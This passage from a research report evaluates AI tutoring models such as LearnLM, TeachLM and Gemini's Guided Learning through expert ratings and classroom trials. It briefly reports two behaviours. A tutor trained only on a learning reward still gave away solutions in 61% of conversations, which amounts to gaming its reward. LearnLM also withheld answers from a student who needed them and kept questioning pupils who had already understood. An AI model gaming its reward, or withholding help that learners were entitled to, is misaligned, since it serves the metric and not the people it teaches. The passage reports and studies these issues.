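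On average, reviewers preferred LearnLM to OpenAI's GPT-4o by 31%, to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11% and to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13%. These figures measure how strongly ratings favoured LearnLM on a seven-point scale, not the share of reviewers who chose it. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro matters most because LearnLM was based on that model and both received the same system instructions. It therefore avoids the main flaw of the 2024 comparison and shows that reviewers thought training improved the tutoring beyond what the prompt alone achieved.

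The people who had played the learners were less convinced. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between it and Claude or Gemini. Those who favoured LearnLM often said that it challenged them or did not give away answers. But one found it "too reticent to help by giving answers" to a student who clearly needed them, and another found it a little patronising. Real pupils with homework due might be less patient than the tutors who were paid to play them.

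The team acknowledged that it did not know how well its ratings would predict learning, and planned to measure outcomes directly. Google and the education company Eedi later ran a trial in British classrooms and reported it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025).

### Who decides how the tutor teaches

With pedagogical instruction following, a teacher drilling verb endings and a teacher leading a debate can each ask for what they need, but they have to write the specification themselves. The training may make a bad instruction more harmful, because the model will follow it more faithfully. A company that earns money from time spent in its app could ask for longer conversations than learners need.

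The LearnLM Team gives different rules for resolving conflicts in two settings. In a classroom, the tutor should follow the teacher's or school's instructions whatever the student says. When people study on their own, the tutor should try to follow the instructions of the company or organisation providing it, but may defer to the learner if those instructions conflict with what the learner wants.

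In another test scenario, a high-school student who found *Hamlet* dry asks about the significance of Yorick's skull and adds, "Be quick." The system instruction tells the tutor to make a plan, guide the student through it and finish once the student has shown understanding. Under the classroom rule, the tutor should carry on with the plan, which is reasonable because the teacher is responsible for what the student learns. But the rule only determines whose instructions take priority. The student has a class discussion the next day and might gain more from a brief explanation than from a long exchange they abandon.

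### Learning from real tutors

In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) argue that no finite set of rules can capture good teaching, because it has to adapt to each learner's circumstances and goals. Perczel and Chow co-founded Polygence, a company that offers one-to-one tutoring on student projects, and Demszky consulted on the paper. Polygence had spent months refining prompts for a GPT-4 tutor, adding instructions as new situations came up, but the prompts could not reliably control even how many questions the tutor asked.

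They instead fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o on Polygence's records of more than 100,000 hours of tutoring. They tested the tutors on a second model trained to imitate Polygence's students. With off-the-shelf models as tutors, these simulated students produced 5–15% of the words in a conversation, while real students produced about 30% with human tutors. Fine-tuning doubled the simulated students' share, increased the number of turns per conversation by 50%, and led the tutor to find out more about each student.

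This is weak support for the argument against rules. The six measures mostly reward similarity to the human sessions used in training, and the authors admit that any model could in principle do well on them if given suitable rules. They did not measure learning, and their company owns the kind of data they say the field needs. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey of the field, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, that supervised fine-tuning teaches the form of tutoring but not how to balance competing educational goals. TeachLM's results are consistent with this conclusion.

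The LearnLM team's failure with human transcripts is not good evidence against human tutoring data in general. TeachLM, which seems to contradict the team's experience, used very different data. Google had 100 typed chats between paid strangers, while Polygence had recordings of students who worked with the same tutor for months. Polygence also used a model to remove personal anecdotes and tidy up the turn-taking, which fixed some of the faults that had made Google's transcripts unusable.

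Real tutors are not always worth copying. In the benchmark used by Macina and colleagues, human tutors gave answers or solved the problem with the student in about 29% of their moves. A model trained to imitate them would learn to do the same.

### Rewarding what the learner can do

Developers could avoid both rules and imitation by rewarding the tutor when the learner improves. Macina and colleagues tried this with a language model as the student. The tutor helped it with one mathematics problem, and the student then attempted a similar problem with the tutor's messages hidden, so that it could use only what it had written itself. This tests transfer, meaning success on new problems that call for what was learned on earlier ones. If the student's success rate rose from p to q, the basic reward was

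(q − p) / (1 − p)

A rise from 40% to 70% would earn 0.5, or half the possible improvement.

A small tutor trained on this reward alone still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, and the simulated student gained almost as much as it did from a tutor that gave away fewer. When the researchers also penalised false statements and giving away the solution, the figure fell to 31%, so a reward based on learning still needed a written rule about how to teach. However, they trained only one tutor of each kind, and a simulated student may benefit from copying in ways that a person would not.

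Other researchers have put more of the specification into the reward. *PEARL* (2026) describes a judge model that scores whole conversations on qualities such as accuracy, Socratic guidance and emotional support. Someone must still define each quality. Adak and colleagues also point out that neither a judge model nor a simulated student is neutral. Only 15 of the 88 tutoring studies they examined trained the tutor's teaching decisions.

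Most of this work also covers only single problems with checkable answers, as *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) points out, and that restriction affects what a tutor learns. The largest tutor that Macina and colleagues trained asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before, without being told to, but it stopped setting independent work entirely. The benefits of independent work appear over several problems, and every training conversation ended after one.

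## What post-training has and has not fixed

Google has added the LearnLM team's teaching data to its main Gemini models, which millions of students use. Teaching experts like the results, but there is less evidence that pupils learn more, and most of it comes from lessons where a teacher or human tutor stayed in charge.

### What experts prefer

In May 2025 the LearnLM Team compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with four rival models, using much the same blind, two-stage method as in December 2024 (*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, 2025). This time 189 educators played the students, trying two models in turn with the same system instruction. About three experts from a pool of 206 then judged each of the 1,333 pairs of conversations.

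Excluding ties, the experts preferred Gemini in 73.2% of its match-ups. They judged it the better tutor 82% of the time against GPT-4o, 74% against OpenAI's o3, 71% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61% against ChatGPT-4o, the version then used in the ChatGPT app.

Gemini and ChatGPT-4o tied for first place, however, when the team asked the educators who had played the students which model had better helped them reach their learning goal. One wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it," but thought it was a bad tutor. Role-players had also been less enthusiastic than reviewers about LearnLM in December 2024.

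The team attributes the difference to a conflict between what students find helpful in the moment and what is good teaching. It cites an experiment by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues at Harvard, in which physics students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. Learners' ratings can therefore favour worse teaching.

Expert ratings avoid that problem but still don't measure learning. An educator playing a confused student already knows the subject, so a later test could not have shown whether the tutoring worked. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) cites the 2024 report by Jurenka and her co-authors as an example of using the preferences of people other than students. It warns that developers can raise such scores without improving students' growth, because a model may reproduce the language of good teaching without the features that cause learning.

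The arena results are also weak evidence about the effect of post-training, because Gemini 2.5 Pro differs from its rivals in many ways and the team did not test a version without the teaching data. The December 2024 comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is better evidence that the training itself changed how experts rated the tutoring.

### Finding the mistake

Post-training seems to have done more to stop models giving away answers than to help them catch students' mistakes. The LearnLM Team also ran a test from Khan Academy, the online-learning charity, in which a model responds to students' work on mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of five models, at 87.4%. It responded correctly to 93.1% of right answers but only 80.1% of wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro also marked the responses, which is a weakness of the test.

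Results were worse in a much messier setting. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), 23 children in grades 5 and 6 built programs in Scratch, a visual programming language for beginners, while talking to a voice version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that could see their screens. None of the 1,170 tutor turns analysed revealed a complete solution. But the tutor missed existing errors in 371 (61.5%) of the 603 turns that concerned errors. Many of the children trusted its answers, though these were not always correct.

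The model was a preview version that had to interpret a changing screen, which is harder than reading typed algebra, and newer models may do better. The study also didn't include an untrained model for comparison. Still, it shows that a tutor can withhold the answer and still leave a child stuck with a broken program.

### The trial with Eedi

The LearnLM Team's trial with Eedi largely removed the difficulty of finding a pupil's mistake. Eedi's mathematics platform uses multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. When a pupil chose a wrong option, the platform identified the probable misconception for LearnLM.

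*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a seven-week trial in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a prewritten hint after a wrong answer and 74 to chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. LearnLM's system instruction was to help pupils find their own mistakes by asking questions, without revealing the answer.

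The 17 human tutors had to approve, edit or replace every message LearnLM drafted. They sent 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% including those where they changed only a character or two, usually an emoji. A later review of their edits found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

The table shows how often pupils succeeded after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance.

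| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second try | Any later question in the unit | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column measures transfer, because the next unit covers a new topic that builds on the previous one. Supervised LearnLM's advantage over human tutors there was 5.5 percentage points (95% credible interval −1.4 to +12.4), and the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that it was better. This is encouraging, but a small disadvantage is still possible, and the test came too soon to show whether the learning lasted.

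Eedi's behavioural scientist, Bibi Groot, suspects that LearnLM had the advantage because it made pupils examine their own reasoning, while the human tutors diagnosed and fixed misconceptions as fast as they could (Eedi, *AI in Education #7*). It is plausible that pupils benefited from this productive struggle, but the trial did not test that explanation.

### What supervision hides

The approval rate of 74.4% per message is less impressive over a whole conversation. If tutors' edits had fallen at random, about 23% of conversations with five drafts (0.744⁵) would have needed no edits.

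The most common edits, about 44%, adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood. One tutor said that pupils often got frustrated and "lost complete interest in the question", so she had to override the model. Another fifth of the edits changed the tone or persona. Without supervision, pupils would have received all these messages unedited, and some might have given up. We cannot tell from the trial how much of LearnLM's 66.2% success rate depended on the tutors preventing this.

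Pupils may also have been more patient because a person was involved. They knew tutors might use AI, but both kinds of chat looked the same on screen, so the social norms that keep a pupil talking to a human teacher could still have influenced them.

The trial also did not include an ordinary Gemini model given the same instruction and information about misconceptions. Its results therefore support the combination of LearnLM, Eedi's question library and expert supervision, but do not show how much LearnLM's special training contributed.

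Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in spring 2026, with 1,525 pupils in ten schools according to Eedi's *Launched*. According to the trial's registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each pupil stays in one of four groups: static material, a human tutor, an AI tutor given the current question and misconception, or an AI tutor also given the pupil's history. The main outcome is a separate standardised test, STAR Maths. Eedi expected results by September but does not appear to have published them by early December.

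Those results will not show how well the tutor works alone, because humans supervise both AI groups. Twelve weeks may also be too short to detect a benefit. In an earlier trial of its ordinary platform with 3,448 pupils, Eedi found no clear benefit after six months but an effect of 0.17 standard deviations after twelve months. In a second trial of the platform, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Teachers in the first trial used Eedi's data to plan their lessons, while most teachers in the second only set homework on the platform.

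### Gemini in Sierra Leone

The best evidence that Guided Learning, Gemini's study mode, can raise test scores comes from a trial in twelve schools in Sierra Leone. The LearnLM Team and the organisation Fab AI report the trial, which involved 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes, in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Jurenka is a core contributor to the paper. Half of the classes used Guided Learning in about half of their lessons for eight weeks in late 2025, and nobody checked its messages before pupils saw them.

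Pupils in the Guided Learning classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488. This would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google also describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That figure is large because pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically gain little in a year.

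The training, or at least the study mode built on it, evidently changed the help pupils received. An automatic analysis classed 76.4% of Gemini's messages as guiding questions and only 2.1% as direct solutions. But the test scores reflect the whole lesson format, in which teachers set the goals and wrote the opening prompts, pupils worked in pairs at a shared device, and the class then discussed what it had learned. The control classes had normal lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of Gemini from that of the lesson plan, or the effect of Guided Learning from that of ordinary Gemini.

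Pupils who started with stronger mathematics gained more, with the estimated effect rising by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of starting skill. If the relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. The team suspects that lower motivation, poorer reading and less familiarity with computers held weaker pupils back, and says that better accuracy, explanations or personalisation will not automatically help them catch up.

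### Tutors working alone

Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, tested AI tutors without a supervisor or teacher. Their 2,383 participants, mostly aged 18 to 23, practised for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. They took a test, spent an hour with a tutor or watching unrelated videos, then took a second test with new questions. The AI tutors were general-purpose models, including several versions of Gemini, given two short prompts.

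Participants with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos. They improved by 0.58 points less than those with human tutors, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.18 to +1.03. The gains with AI and human tutors met the researchers' criterion for equivalence overall and in mathematics, but the researchers could not establish equivalence for the verbal section.

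This is good evidence that current models can teach willing adults for an hour without help. It is less informative about reluctant pupils, because the researchers excluded sessions in which learners made little effort or often switched browser tabs. Both are signs of the behaviour that makes an AI tutor hard to use at school.

StudentBench also suggests that training influences teaching style. It counted six simple behaviours in tutoring conversations, such as asking a student to explain. Although all the models had the same basic prompts, models from the same company scored alike, and scores from different companies did not overlap. But a recognisable style is not necessarily more effective. Anthropic's models did well when experts compared lesson plans, while four of the five largest gains among the strongest mathematics students came from Gemini tutors.

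Other recent results are less favourable. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports a study in which AI tutoring was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. According to Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), one tool in the study struggled to give high-quality feedback. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts an AI tutor that may have helped struggling middle-school pupils with an assistant that reduced college students' engagement and lowered their grades.

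### What better replies may not change

Post-training can improve the next message in a chat, but some of a good tutor's work takes place over months. In the Eedi trial, LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions, whereas a human tutor could greet a returning pupil by name and remember helping her twice before. Giving the model the pupil's history would be an easy way to close part of this gap, and Eedi's larger trial should show whether it helps. That history could tell the model that a pupil once confused area with perimeter, but knowing this is different from having a relationship that makes her want to try again.

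Other parts of a tutoring system can use a pupil's history too. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trial with 770 high-school students learning Python. Its system combined a chatbot with an algorithm that chose each student's next problem. The combination raised end-of-semester exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations without extra teaching time. The researchers credit the personalised order of the problems, not personalisation of the chatbot, so improving only the wording of replies may miss some of the available benefit.

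Dependence is another effect that can't be seen in a single reply. Jurenka and her co-authors made LearnLM-Tutor available to students on an online programming course from Arizona State University. It had 74 users, ten of whom they interviewed. Three were unsure whether they could continue without the tutor. They may have become dependent on it, or they may have valued help on a course they would otherwise have studied alone. The pilot had no comparison group and too few interviews to show which, but it does show that learners can like a tutor for reasons that should also worry its developers.

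The hardest limit to train away is that students can leave the tutoring mode. OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode, launched in July 2025, from system instructions written with teachers and learning experts, and let students switch it off during a conversation. Anthropic also made Claude's learning mode optional. Gemini users can leave Guided Learning and ask the same question in an ordinary chat. Even a perfectly trained study mode therefore depends on students choosing it each time over an easier option.

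In Sierra Leone, the researchers removed this choice by locking pupils' accounts to Guided Learning. Ghahramani (2026) reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that the share of questions seeking a solution fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last, and takes this as proof that pupils wanted to understand. The pupils may also have learned that asking for the answer did not work. A pupil at home who can easily switch to an ordinary chatbot has less reason to stop asking for answers.

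Knowing the risk of relying on help may not be enough to avoid it. Eedi describes a chess experiment in which players who could request hints whenever they liked did worse than players who received tips at regular intervals. The players who could request hints knew that doing so was hurting their learning, but kept asking. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham learned some Esperanto. One group had ChatGPT and brief written advice on using it to learn, another had ChatGPT without the advice, and a third could only browse the web. The three groups' results did not differ detectably on a test without AI.

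Trials in England should soon test study modes more directly. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies to investigate how AI affects how…*, researchers plan to give Year 9 pupils Guided Learning for mathematics homework in 2027 and compare it with their usual homework support. Another trial will compare revision using the guided mode of Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, revision using the standard mode, and revision without AI, then test pupils one to two weeks later. This trial includes the comparison with ordinary chat that the Sierra Leone trial lacked.

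Such trials are still rare. For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched a Stanford collection of more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. None of those measured effects on students in American schools. In these papers, students did better at mathematics practice, programming projects and writing while they had AI tools, but results were mixed when they worked without them. Tools with teaching safeguards, such as tutoring chatbots that explain reasoning step by step instead of giving direct answers, showed more promise than general-purpose ones.
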